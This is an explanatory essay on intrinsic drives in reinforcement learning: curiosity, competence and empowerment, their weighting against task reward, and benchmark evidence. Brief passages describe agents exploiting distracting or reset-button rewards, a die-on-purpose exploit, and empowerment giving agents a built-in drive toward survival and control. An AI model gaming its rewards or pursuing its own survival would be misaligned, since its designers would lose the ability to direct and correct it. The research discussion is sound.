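The first term is how much the agent's state reveals about its label, and the second is how varied its actions are for a given state and label. With four equally likely labels, the first term reaches its maximum of 2 bits if each label takes the robot to a different room, because the room then identifies the label. It is 0 if the robot always ends up in the hall. But the first term is also 2 bits if each label takes the robot to a different corner of the same kitchen, so the agent can get the full reward from skills that are easy to tell apart but not very useful.

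An agent can also set its own goals. It picks an outcome, such as a full cutlery basket, rewards itself for reaching it, and then picks another. What it practises depends on how it picks. Suppose the robot opens cupboards 98% of the time, fills the cutlery basket 50% of the time, up from 30% last week, and has never juggled eggs. If it picks the goal it is improving at fastest, which is learning progress applied to ability, it will practise with the cutlery. If it picks the goal it is most likely to achieve, it will keep opening cupboards. The agent in Sutton's OaK design sets its own subtasks, so it also needs a good way to choose them.

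### Control

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a drive for keeping one's options open. *Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent could have on what it later observes:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S' \mid s)$$

The agent's actions $A$ can be seen as a message sent into the world, and its later observation $S'$ as the message received. The mutual information $I$ is how much the observation reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent could achieve through its choice of actions, which information theorists call the channel capacity.

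If each action has only one possible result, this formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move north, south, east or west unless a wall blocks it.

| Position | Squares within 1 step | Empowerment (bits) | Squares within 2 steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
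| Middle of an open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| End of a corridor | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent driven to seek empowerment leaves a corridor for open floor even when no task requires it to. In a 10×10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning the agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on its starting square. The squares with the most empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others, so the agent could find central places by looking only five steps ahead.

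Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can perceive its influence. If the grid contains a box that the agent can push, empowerment is higher near the box, but only for an agent that can see the box. Randomness reduces empowerment. On a floor so slippery that every move ends on a random neighbouring square, the agent visits many squares but has an empowerment of 0, because its choices don't affect where it goes.

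Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration. It measures what the agent could do, so an agent in the middle of the floor can get the highest value without learning anything. It also gives the agent no reason to go somewhere with few options, such as the end of a corridor, even if the dirty dishes are there. If the agent can plan far enough ahead to reach every square from every other one, all squares have the same empowerment and the drive no longer favours any of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

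Empowerment is also expensive to compute exactly. Five actions over ten steps give nearly ten million sequences to compare. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common shortcut, in which a second model $q$ guesses which action took the agent from one state to the next:

$$r^{i}_t = \log_2 q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log_2 \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the agent has only the four moves and chooses each with probability 1/4. In the middle of the floor, the model can identify the move from the agent's new square, so the reward is $\log_2 1 - \log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves work and give 2 bits each. The other two leave the agent in place, so the model assigns each a probability of 1/2, and each gives 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, slightly below the corner's true empowerment of 1.58, which the agent would reach if it bumped into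 the walls less often.

### Adding a drive to the task

Designers usually add the drive to the task reward with a weight, $\beta$:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

It is hard to choose $\beta$. Suppose each episode lasts ten steps. The agent can spend them on its task, which gives a reward of 1 at the end, or in a room where something new happens at every step, for an intrinsic reward of 0.2 each time. Ignoring discounting, the room is worth

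$$\beta \times 10 \times 0.2 = 2\beta$$

so once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, the best policy is to stay in the room and never do the task.

If the novelty fades, so that the $n$th step in the room gives $0.2/n$, the room is worth

$$\beta \times 0.2 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.59\,\beta$$

and the threshold rises to about 1.7. It matters a lot whether the agent remembers the room from one episode to the next. If it does, its second visit starts at $n = 11$ and is worth only about $0.13\beta$, which raises the threshold to about 7.5. With $\beta = 2$, this agent would spend one episode in the room and then get to work. An agent whose count restarted every episode would never leave.

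A very low $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem either. If every step costs the robot 0.01 in electricity, a novelty reward of 0.2 covers that cost only if $\beta$ is above 0.05. The thresholds also apply only if the agent knows what the task is worth. An agent that has never completed the task has no task reward to weigh against the room, so any $\beta$ high enough to cover the electricity will draw it in.

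*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that an exploration bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus can bias the final policy. Other built-in drives can also distort an agent's choices. In a one-step example from *IncentRL* (2026), the agent is penalized for outcomes that differ from the ones its designer prefers. Once the weight on that penalty exceeds about 0.72, the best action gives up the whole task reward.

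Sometimes a drive and a task don't conflict. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a memory task in which more correct answers can only increase the agent's bonus. It proves that a bonus of any weight leaves the best policies unchanged in this task, subject to a condition on the discount factor when rewards are sparse. The lock with a display is similar, because the agent can see a new number only by getting closer to opening the lock. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, but the curiosity, competence and control rewards above do not have that form.

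Burda and colleagues had to decide how to treat rewards when the player dies. If the agent's future curiosity reward ends with the game, dying means losing the reward for everything it might still have discovered, and it becomes too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. So they let the curiosity reward continue into the next game. They couldn't do the same with the task reward, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. They therefore learned a separate value function for each reward and added the two.

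### The noisy TV

An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can get stuck on random events, such as coin tosses, because their novelty never fades. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which such an agent keeps watching a television showing static because it can never predict the next picture. In the example above, a room with a coin toss would keep the reward at 0.2 a step and the threshold at 0.5, however long the agent had been there.

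In a separate study, Burda and others tried this by giving a curious agent a TV and an action that changed the channel. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that they found the TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task.

The same thing can happen without a TV. To compare with their own method, Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting what came next. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the boundary between two rooms the agent couldn't know whether one more step would take it across. It ended up going back and forth between the rooms.

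The agent with random network distillation didn't do this, but once it had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent rarely managed to get into them. Distillation also doesn't fully solve the original problem. Each prediction problem has a fixed answer, but a TV that never shows the same picture twice keeps creating new problems until the second network can handle any picture.

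Rewarding learning progress handles noisy TVs better in principle, since the agent learns nothing from static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward of this type and cites evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. It still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, because distinguishing what an agent doesn't know yet from what nobody could know is very hard.

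Even without noise, novelty bonuses have a weakness because they mostly reward the next new thing. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, and the agent needs two keys for the last two doors, so it must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their bonus gave too little incentive to save the keys, and the agent saved them only rarely, by luck.

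### Does the best policy for a drive explore best?

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) sets aside the difficulty of learning and looks at the policies that would earn the most intrinsic reward. It ranks policies by the evidence they collect. Policy A explores better than policy B if you could use A's records to simulate whatever B would have seen, but not the reverse.

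Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits that the agent can change by pressing buttons, in colours that vary at random. The agent hears the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing by playing.

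Over any long enough period, a count-based bonus favours playing, because the display keeps producing different observations. A reward for surprise does too, because the colours are random. Empowerment also favours playing, because the agent can control the digits, which are worth one bit at each step when the display is active. An agent with a drive for control therefore won't be drawn to a TV that only shows static, but it can be drawn to one it controls with a remote.

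Information gain favours inspection over listening if the agent has a deadline or discounts the future. Over an endless life without discounting, both choices yield two bits in total, because an agent that listens for long enough will hear any alarm that is going to ring.

How one measures a change in belief can also affect which policy earns more reward. Suppose 16 equally likely worlds differ in four yes-or-no facts. One policy learns all four facts at once, while another learns three of them one at a time and never learns the fourth. The first policy gains 4 bits of information and the second gains 3, so a reward for information gain favours the first. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities at each step, the order reverses. Learning a single fact rules out half of the remaining worlds, so their probabilities fall by 0.5 in total and the others rise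 by 0.5, for a reward of 1. Learning three facts in a row therefore earns 3. Learning everything at once raises one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, which earns only 1.875, so this reward favours the policy that learns less.

Viteri and colleagues also show that if there is a finite number of possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, undiscounted information gain always gives a higher score to a policy that explores better. This supports the view that information gain is the right ideal, although it remains hard to compute.

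The alarm example shows that a drive can favour a policy that explores badly, but not how often this happens. The result also depends heavily on the choice being permanent, since an agent that could inspect first and play afterwards would lose very little by inspecting.

Metoyer found the opposite problem, a drive whose best policy is fine but which a standard learning algorithm handles badly. His agents played two small grid games in which they had to find a key and unlock a door. They had needs for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents earned reward for reducing them, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. Because an agent earns only reductions in need, it can never collect more than the need it started with, 0.75 in total. On all 200 layouts he sampled for each game, some way of solving the task earned more than this, so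 the best policy solves the task on every sampled layout.

He then gave the agents a button that reset all their needs to zero. The best policy presses it once or twice and still solves the task. But agents with the button solved the first game in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and the second game in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20. Most agents with the button never did much better than acting at random. In the first game, a penalty of 0.1 per press fixed the problem in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

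Metoyer tested one learning algorithm on two toy games, though he recorded his predictions in advance and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. A $\beta$ below the threshold ensures that doing the task is the best policy, but if his finding holds more generally, an easy source of intrinsic reward can still prevent the agent from learning that policy.

### What their proponents want drives for

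Schmidhuber argues that curiosity prepares an agent for tasks that nobody has set yet. As Elmoznino and colleagues present this approach, an agent should collect whatever data most improves its model of the world, because a good model can help with any later task. The same tradition includes the "artificial scientist", which *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes as a system that keeps inventing its own questions as well as answering the ones it is given.

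Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding machines for getting better at prediction, and wrote about such drives as a basis for "autonomous mental development". The idea is that a robot could progress from simple abilities to harder ones without an engineer choosing each lesson. Singh and colleagues gave a similar reason for their playroom. Engineers usually design a new reward for each problem, but an animal has one motivational system for all its problems, and the skills it learns in play are useful later.

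These are good reasons to want a drive when tasks are unknown or their rewards are rare, but a drive is not the only solution. The agent can also learn to open the lock from a person's demonstration or from earlier training on similar locks. The case for a drive is therefore stronger for an agent that starts from nothing than for one that has plenty of examples to learn from.

Daniel Polani and his co-authors base their case for empowerment on evolution. Selection gives an organism very little feedback and can't prepare it for every situation, so the organism would benefit from a general way to judge how good a situation is from its immediate surroundings. They suggest that animals without a specific goal behave *as if* they were maximising empowerment, but not that animals calculate it. They say the work so far is not conclusive.

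They also claim that empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to death, because a dead agent has no influence and so has zero empowerment. When several agents share a world, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Bostrom and Omohundro expect capable agents to seek survival and resources as a means to other goals, but a designer who builds in empowerment rewards the agent directly for survival and control.

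## Do agents with such drives outperform agents trained on task reward alone?

To find out what a drive adds, a researcher trains two copies of the same agent in the same environment, one on the task reward alone and the other on the task reward plus an intrinsic reward. The researcher has to compare only their task scores, because an agent rewarded for novelty will naturally find more of it. Training also depends on chance, so careful researchers repeat each version from several random starting points, called *seeds*, and compare the averages.

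Few famous results fully meet this standard, and averages can mislead even when they do. Burda and colleagues ran one of their best settings for Montezuma's Revenge with five seeds and later with ten, and found a large discrepancy between the results. They think this is mostly because a few choices, such as whether the player goes left or right out of the first room, strongly affect the final score. A change in their code may also have contributed.

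### Montezuma's Revenge with and without a bonus

Burda and colleagues tested a bonus called random network distillation on six hard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The best earlier average score they cited for that game, from an agent that learned without human demonstrations, was 3,700, compared with 4,753 for an average human. The researchers trained a standard learning algorithm called PPO with and without the bonus for 1.97 billion frames per game, which is about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. They also tried a different bonus, which rewarded errors in predicting what comes next.

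| Game | Task reward only | With random network distillation | With a prediction-error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a big difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In Pitfall!, no version ever found a reward. The choice of drive also mattered. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus, which kept stepping back and forth between two rooms, did worse than the agent with no bonus.

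The discount factor $\gamma$ and the number of parallel copies of the game also affected scores. Rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart, and a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead is worth $0.99^{500}$, about 0.007, if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but about 0.61 if $\gamma$ is 0.999. Burda and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the task reward greatly improved the scores of the agent with the bonus. They used 0.999 for the plain agent too, so the comparison in the table is fair in that respect. When they collected experience from 1,024 copies of the game at once, the average score rose to 10,070.

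### Curiosity with no task reward

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, these agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a peak of 6,700 points. The agents needed keys to open doors, and the game gives points for keys.

The scores didn't stay high because once picking up a key had become familiar, the agent had no reason to keep doing it. Agents whose bonus continued after a death found more rooms than agents whose bonus ended at death.

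Earlier the same year, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents trained on curiosity alone in 54 standard environments, including the Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well without any task reward, and the curiosity reward often aligned with the score the game's designers had written.

This is good evidence that curiosity can teach useful skills, but games may be an unusually favourable case. Their designers want to keep people interested, so they tend to put points near new scenery, and dying sends the player back to a place they have already seen. Kitchens aren't designed this way, so seeking novelty in one may not lead an agent to useful tasks such as washing the dishes.

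### Sixty games instead of one

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration, and researchers often adjusted their bonuses to do well on it. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked how well the bonuses worked on other games. They added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with five runs per game. For comparison, they trained Rainbow with simple random exploration, in which it chose every action at random at first and only one in a hundred after a million frames.

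They first tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where random network distillation and two count-based bonuses all averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than random exploration. Random network distillation, the newest of the three, did no better than the count-based bonuses.

The benefit didn't extend to the other six games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore. These are some of the average scores a quarter of the way through training:

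| Game | Random exploration | Random network distillation | Count-based bonus | Prediction-error bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 2,076 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −4 | −14 | −13 |

The 12,156 average for Private Eye stands out, but one or two lucky runs can raise an average of five. In the full training curves, Taïga and colleagues saw no difference between random exploration and the bonuses on these six games, except on Gravitar, where random exploration was clearly better.

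The most telling comparison between the two studies is on Venture, where Burda and colleagues' agent without a bonus scored 0 after a year's worth of play, while Taïga and colleagues' agent without a bonus, Rainbow, scored 1,460 after about ten days' worth. The studies differ in many ways, but the better learner gained most of the points that the bonus had added for Burda and colleagues. Taïga and colleagues suggest one reason is that Rainbow stores its past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare success without a bonus to make it seek out that success again.

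Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. Bonuses that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the rest. The only method that improved on random exploration across the suite adds random noise to the agent's neural network and uses no bonus.

Tuning the bonuses on such an unusual game might have made them too strong for ordinary ones, so Taïga and colleagues retuned two of them on five easier games. This changed little on other games. When they extended training to a billion frames, the only improvement on the hard games was for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. They think a bonus may collapse after long training, leaving the agent little reason to explore.

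These results fit the idea that a drive makes up for an agent's limits. Most Atari games give rewards often enough that a good learner can find them with a few random actions, and a novelty bonus then mainly distracts it. The study provides less evidence about tasks where rewards are very rare, since only one or two of the 60 games clearly needed a bonus.

### An agent that adjusts its own curiosity

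A bonus with one fixed weight is too strong for some games or too weak for others. Agent57, a DeepMind system, adjusts the weight as it plays. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system was the first learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari test. The two best earlier agents had done so on 52 and 51 games, and often learned nothing in the games where they failed.

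Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount factor. The novelty reward starts with a measure of how new a situation is within the current game. Agent57 multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 5, which uses random network distillation to measure how new the situation is over the agent's whole life. Because the factor never falls below 1, a room that the agent has visited a thousand times still earns a bonus the first time the agent enters it in each game. This avoids the collapse that Taïga and colleagues describe.

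At the start of each game, a controller picks one of the 32 policies based on their recent task scores, ignoring novelty. It therefore picks a strongly curious policy only as long as that policy leads to more points. Much as in the outer process of Singh and colleagues' framework, the task score determines which reward the agent learns from, but here this happens within one agent's training instead of over many lives.

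Agent57 is the strongest Atari result for built-in drives, but it doesn't isolate what the drive contributed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also let the controller choose the discount factor, which they point out would work without any novelty reward, and let the agent learn from longer stretches of play. On Solaris, one of the hard games, learning from longer stretches alone helped an earlier agent that had no novelty bonus. In Skiing, another hard game, the player gets a reward only at the end, based on time and missed gates. The difficulty is working out which early mistake lost time, and seeking novelty doesn't help with that.

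Agent57 also needed a lot of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 points in the game Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, which is about 47 years of play. MEME, a later agent that builds on Agent57, scored 83,683 after 1 billion. At that point MEME was ahead of Agent57 in all twelve games from Alien to Boxing, and in half of them it also beat Agent57's score at 90 billion. Better learning from the same amount of play made a large difference even to an agent that already had a drive.

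### Does the bonus have to last?

Byrnes suggested that designers could switch curiosity off once an agent is capable enough. Removing a curiosity bonus gradually also guarantees that the agent's final goal is the task alone. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried gradual removal on Montezuma's Revenge. Their agents started with the random network distillation bonus, which shrank steadily and reached zero halfway through training. The agents learned well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Their final average score was lower than that of agents that kept the bonus, though the difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.059$, with 20 seeds each).

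So in this game the agent still needed the drive when the drive was removed. This suggests that an ordinary game-playing learner doesn't learn to do without the drive through practice alone. It doesn't refute Byrnes, who was thinking of systems that can reason about what information is useful.

Methods based on potential-based shaping did badly too, despite their guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. One of them pays the novelty reward as usual and takes it all back on the last step of the game. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the final charge has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels:

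$$F_{N-1} = -\frac{U_0}{\gamma^{\,N-1}}$$

Here $U_0$ is the discounted total of the bonuses so far and $N$ is the number of steps in the game. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a game of 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times $U_0$. An agent that received such a penalty stopped learning and never scored a point.

Forbes and colleagues therefore designed a correction that leaves most of the bonus unchanged. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task and for novelty. Suppose the kitchen robot expects 5 plates from going to the sink and 4 from opening a cupboard, but the novelty bonus makes the cupboard look better overall. The correction lowers the bonus for the cupboard until the sink's total value is slightly higher. If the same action has the higher value in both estimates, the correction does nothing.

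The best version, which phases the correction in during training, beat the agents with the uncorrected bonus ($p = 0.038$). The evidence is modest because the researchers tried three versions on a single game, but it suggests a way to keep a drive while it is useful without letting it outweigh the task reward.

### Exploring without a bonus

Some agents reach distant goals without any bonus for novelty. The best-known is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Mining a diamond takes many thousands of actions, because a player must first gather wood, make tools, mine iron and smelt it. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and trains on its predictions.

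Dreamer's policy does earn something besides the task reward, an *entropy* term:

$$\eta \, H(\pi) = -\,\eta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy bonus is largest when the agent chooses evenly among its actions and zero when it always picks the same one. Dreamer sets the bonus's weight, $\eta$, to 0.0003 and scales large task returns down to a range of about 1. With four actions, the bonus is at most $0.0003 \times \ln 4$, about 0.0004 per decision, so a clear difference in task reward easily outweighs it. The bonus matters mainly when the agent sees no difference between its options, because it then keeps the agent's choices varied.

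On a loose definition, this counts as an intrinsic reward, since the agent gets it whether or not its actions help with the task. But it isn't a drive for curiosity, competence or control, because an agent can earn just as much of it in an empty room as at the entrance to an unexplored cave. It works more like the occasional random actions in Taïga and colleagues' baseline, and anyone who called it a drive would have to call those a drive too.

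Dreamer earned 1 point the first time in each game that it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. People who knew how the game worked had chosen these items as steps toward the diamond. With a reward for diamonds alone, Dreamer would have faced a problem much more like the lock with no display. Hafner and colleagues also found that Dreamer relied mostly on learning to predict its observations, which supports Silver and colleagues' point that an agent can learn from far more than its reward. Dreamer's success shows that a drive isn't necessary for this kind of task, but without a version that had a novelty bonus, we can't tell whether one would have helped.

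In *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (2025), Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave a simulated robot arm one image-like observation of the finished task, such as a block in its target position, and told it to reach that state on every attempt. It got no reward for partial progress, no demonstrations and no bonus for novelty. The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever completed the task. Once it could do the task reliably, it explored less.

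The method uses every attempt, including failures, to learn to estimate how likely each action is to lead to any given later state. The agent then picks the action that looks most likely to lead to the goal. An attempt that ends with the block in the wrong place still teaches the agent how to move blocks. This explains why the agent learns from failure, but Liu and colleagues admit that they lack a clear theoretical explanation for why it explores so well.

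The result counts against the view that sparse goals always need an added drive. But it depends on the designer providing a picture of the goal, which contains much more information than a reward of 1 on success because the agent can compare it with everything it sees. We can't give our robot a picture of the dishwasher tablets' hiding place if nobody knows where they are.

### What human text provides

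Unlike these agents, large language models go through *pretraining* before any reinforcement learning. Developers train them to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, so they can already make sensible guesses about which steps tend to work.

The lock with 20 choices shows how much that is worth. An agent that chooses between left and right at random opens it about once in a million tries. Suppose pretraining makes each choice correct with a probability of 0.7. The chance of getting all 20 right is

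$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

or about one in 1,250. At 0.9 per choice, it is about one in 8. At that rate, a reward for opening the lock soon gives the learner successes to build on, and it needs no curiosity to find the first one.

The same arithmetic shows where pretraining fails. If human habit is misleading at just one step, so that the model gets that step right only once in a hundred tries, the chance of success falls from one in 8 to about one in 740. If the right answer requires several steps that people would rarely take, the agent does about as badly as the random player, or worse, because it keeps making the same plausible mistakes.

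Pretraining supports the practical argument that designers needn't add drives, because a pretrained model often needs only a task reward afterwards. But it doesn't support the stronger conjecture that reward alone is enough, since the model gets much of its ability from imitation. It also isn't clear evidence against drives, because the people who wrote the training text explored out of curiosity, ambition or boredom and recorded what they found. A model trained on their writing gets the results of that exploration without needing its own drive to explore.

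Pretraining is best treated as a third ingredient alongside task reward and built-in drives. It plays a role similar to inherited knowledge in animals, but it supplies far more facts. How much it helps with a new problem depends on how far the problem is from anything people have written about.

### Novelty rewards for language models

Reasoning training typically gives a language model maths problems and rewards right answers. Over time, the model tends to settle on a few kinds of solution, so researchers have tried rewarding variety as well. Dai and colleagues did this in 2025 with Curiosity-Driven Exploration. One of its signals is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely an answer is under the model's own probabilities. If the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is $1/0.9$, about 1.1. If it gave each word 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the bonus is larger. Dai and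 colleagues report a gain of about three points on AIME, a competition for strong school students, over the same training without the bonus.

Three points is a useful but modest gain, and it comes from problems with known answers in a subject that the training text covers well. Still, it suggests that pretraining doesn't remove all the benefit of an exploration bonus.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that CDE and a related method called CoVo do not reward curiosity, because they measure how varied a model's own output is, while curiosity concerns how the world responds to what the agent does. A model can produce an unusual answer without finding anything out. The paper accepts that variety helps, for example by getting a model to stop repeating the same kind of answer, but it classes this as a wider search of what the model already knows.

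The argument extends to language-model agents in general. While such an agent works on a task, its network normally stays fixed and only the text it is responding to changes. Developers can make it try more options by sampling its answers more randomly or searching through many of them, which *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* calls *stochastic* exploration. A curious agent would have to act in order to learn, keep what it learned after the text had gone from its working memory, and choose its own question when nobody has set one.

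The paper's example is an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic explorer generates hypotheses and tests them in any order, adding each failure to its notes. A curious agent predicts what each hypothesis implies for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment whose result would best distinguish between the hypotheses.

Language models do learn from the text in front of them. A model that has read about twenty failed experiments predicts the next one better, without any change to its network. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* grants that this may count as learning, but argues that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and that it is lost when the text is removed. The paper also argues that an agent that uses tools, for example by running commands, interacts with its environment but may not improve its predictions as a result. It cites a 2026 study by Engländer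 and colleagues in which agents came across useful information and failed to act on it.

This is a reasonable point about terminology but an incomplete argument about capability, because the paper introduces no new system and reports no experiment in which a properly curious agent did better on a task. Its description of curiosity also allows curiosity to be a means to task reward. An agent could satisfy the first four conditions by planning carefully to get that reward, although the paper calls for predicted improvement, not task reward alone, to guide its actions. The proposed test would help by offering the agent two actions that are equally good for the task, checking whether it prefers the more informative one, and then removing the intrinsic signal to see whether the preference disappears.

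In a system called WorldLLM, a language model keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary sentences and revises them as results come in, without any task reward. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a reward for prediction errors worked best there. A reward for learning progress, which should be better in theory, did worse because it was hard to estimate.

Language models might make it possible to estimate learning progress with less computation. Measuring it usually means retraining a model after every observation, but a language model's predictions change as soon as it reads something new. Elmoznino and colleagues propose comparing how well a language model predicts later observations when an earlier one is in its text and when it is hidden. If including what was in the first cupboard raises the probability of a later observation from 0.25 to 0.5, the cupboard observation scores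 one bit.

They prove that no practical reward of this kind measures information gain exactly in every environment. One problem is that a robot that sees an open door earns a reward for predicting that the next image will also show an open door, though it has learned nothing general. The method does work when each result depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the world, as when a scientist chooses a series of independent experiments. In controlled tests of this type, the trained policies explored well. The tests had no task reward, so they don't show whether such a drive would raise an agent's score on a task.

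Task reward can also produce exploration in language models if the designer counts it over several attempts. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or try an unknown one, which has a one in four chance of paying 3 every time and otherwise pays nothing. In a single attempt, the unknown option is worth only 0.75, so the agent should play safe. Over five attempts, playing safe earns 5. Trying the unknown option first and switching if it fails earns

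$$\tfrac14 \times 15 + \tfrac34 \times 4 = 6.75$$

so the best policy explores, and it has no reason to once the facts are known. Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to language-model agents in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and report gains over ordinary reinforcement learning in puzzles such as Sokoban and Minesweeper. The reward in their experiments came from the task, but they spread it over several games.

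### Games without instructions

A test of exploration for language models has to avoid anything they could have read about. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to do this by placing an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. The agent has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figure.

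This looked like good evidence that pretraining and task rewards had left a gap that a drive might fill. The models knew an enormous amount but didn't investigate efficiently when that knowledge didn't apply. Six months later, the gap was much smaller. In the foundation's September 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the test, and the Standard one is the same for every company's model.

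On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from how the software handled the collected information. Similarly, the bird that could remember which corridors it had checked ate more worms than the forgetful bird with a bonus for searching. Agents that seem to lack curiosity may often be failing to remember what they have already tried.

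We can't tell from the score whether anything like a drive contributed to the 62.7%. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, so we know it trains them this way. The published results don't include which rewards Astra learned from, whether any of them rewarded novelty or information, or how much of its practice took place in games like these. A model could learn to investigate unfamiliar games from a plain reward for winning thousands of varied ones, for the same reason that the agent with five attempts tries the unknown option. It could also learn to do so from a bonus for each new discovery. Both kinds of training could produce the same score, and only OpenAI can compare them by training the same model both ways.

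## What do animals and evolution show?

Both sides cite animals. Silver and colleagues explain a squirrel's abilities by its need to avoid hunger, while advocates of built-in drives point out that squirrels and children explore when they aren't hungry. Psychologists had a similar dispute in the mid-twentieth century.

### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

The American psychologist Clark Hull thought that all behaviour starts from a few bodily needs. As Singh and colleagues summarise his theory, a lack of food or water creates a primary drive, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. Anything that regularly comes before such a reward becomes rewarding too, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. In reinforcement learning terms, Hull's animals have a few built-in rewards and learn a value function that predicts them. On this theory, a rat explores only because exploring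 has led it to food or safety before.

In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles, although nobody gave them anything for it. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

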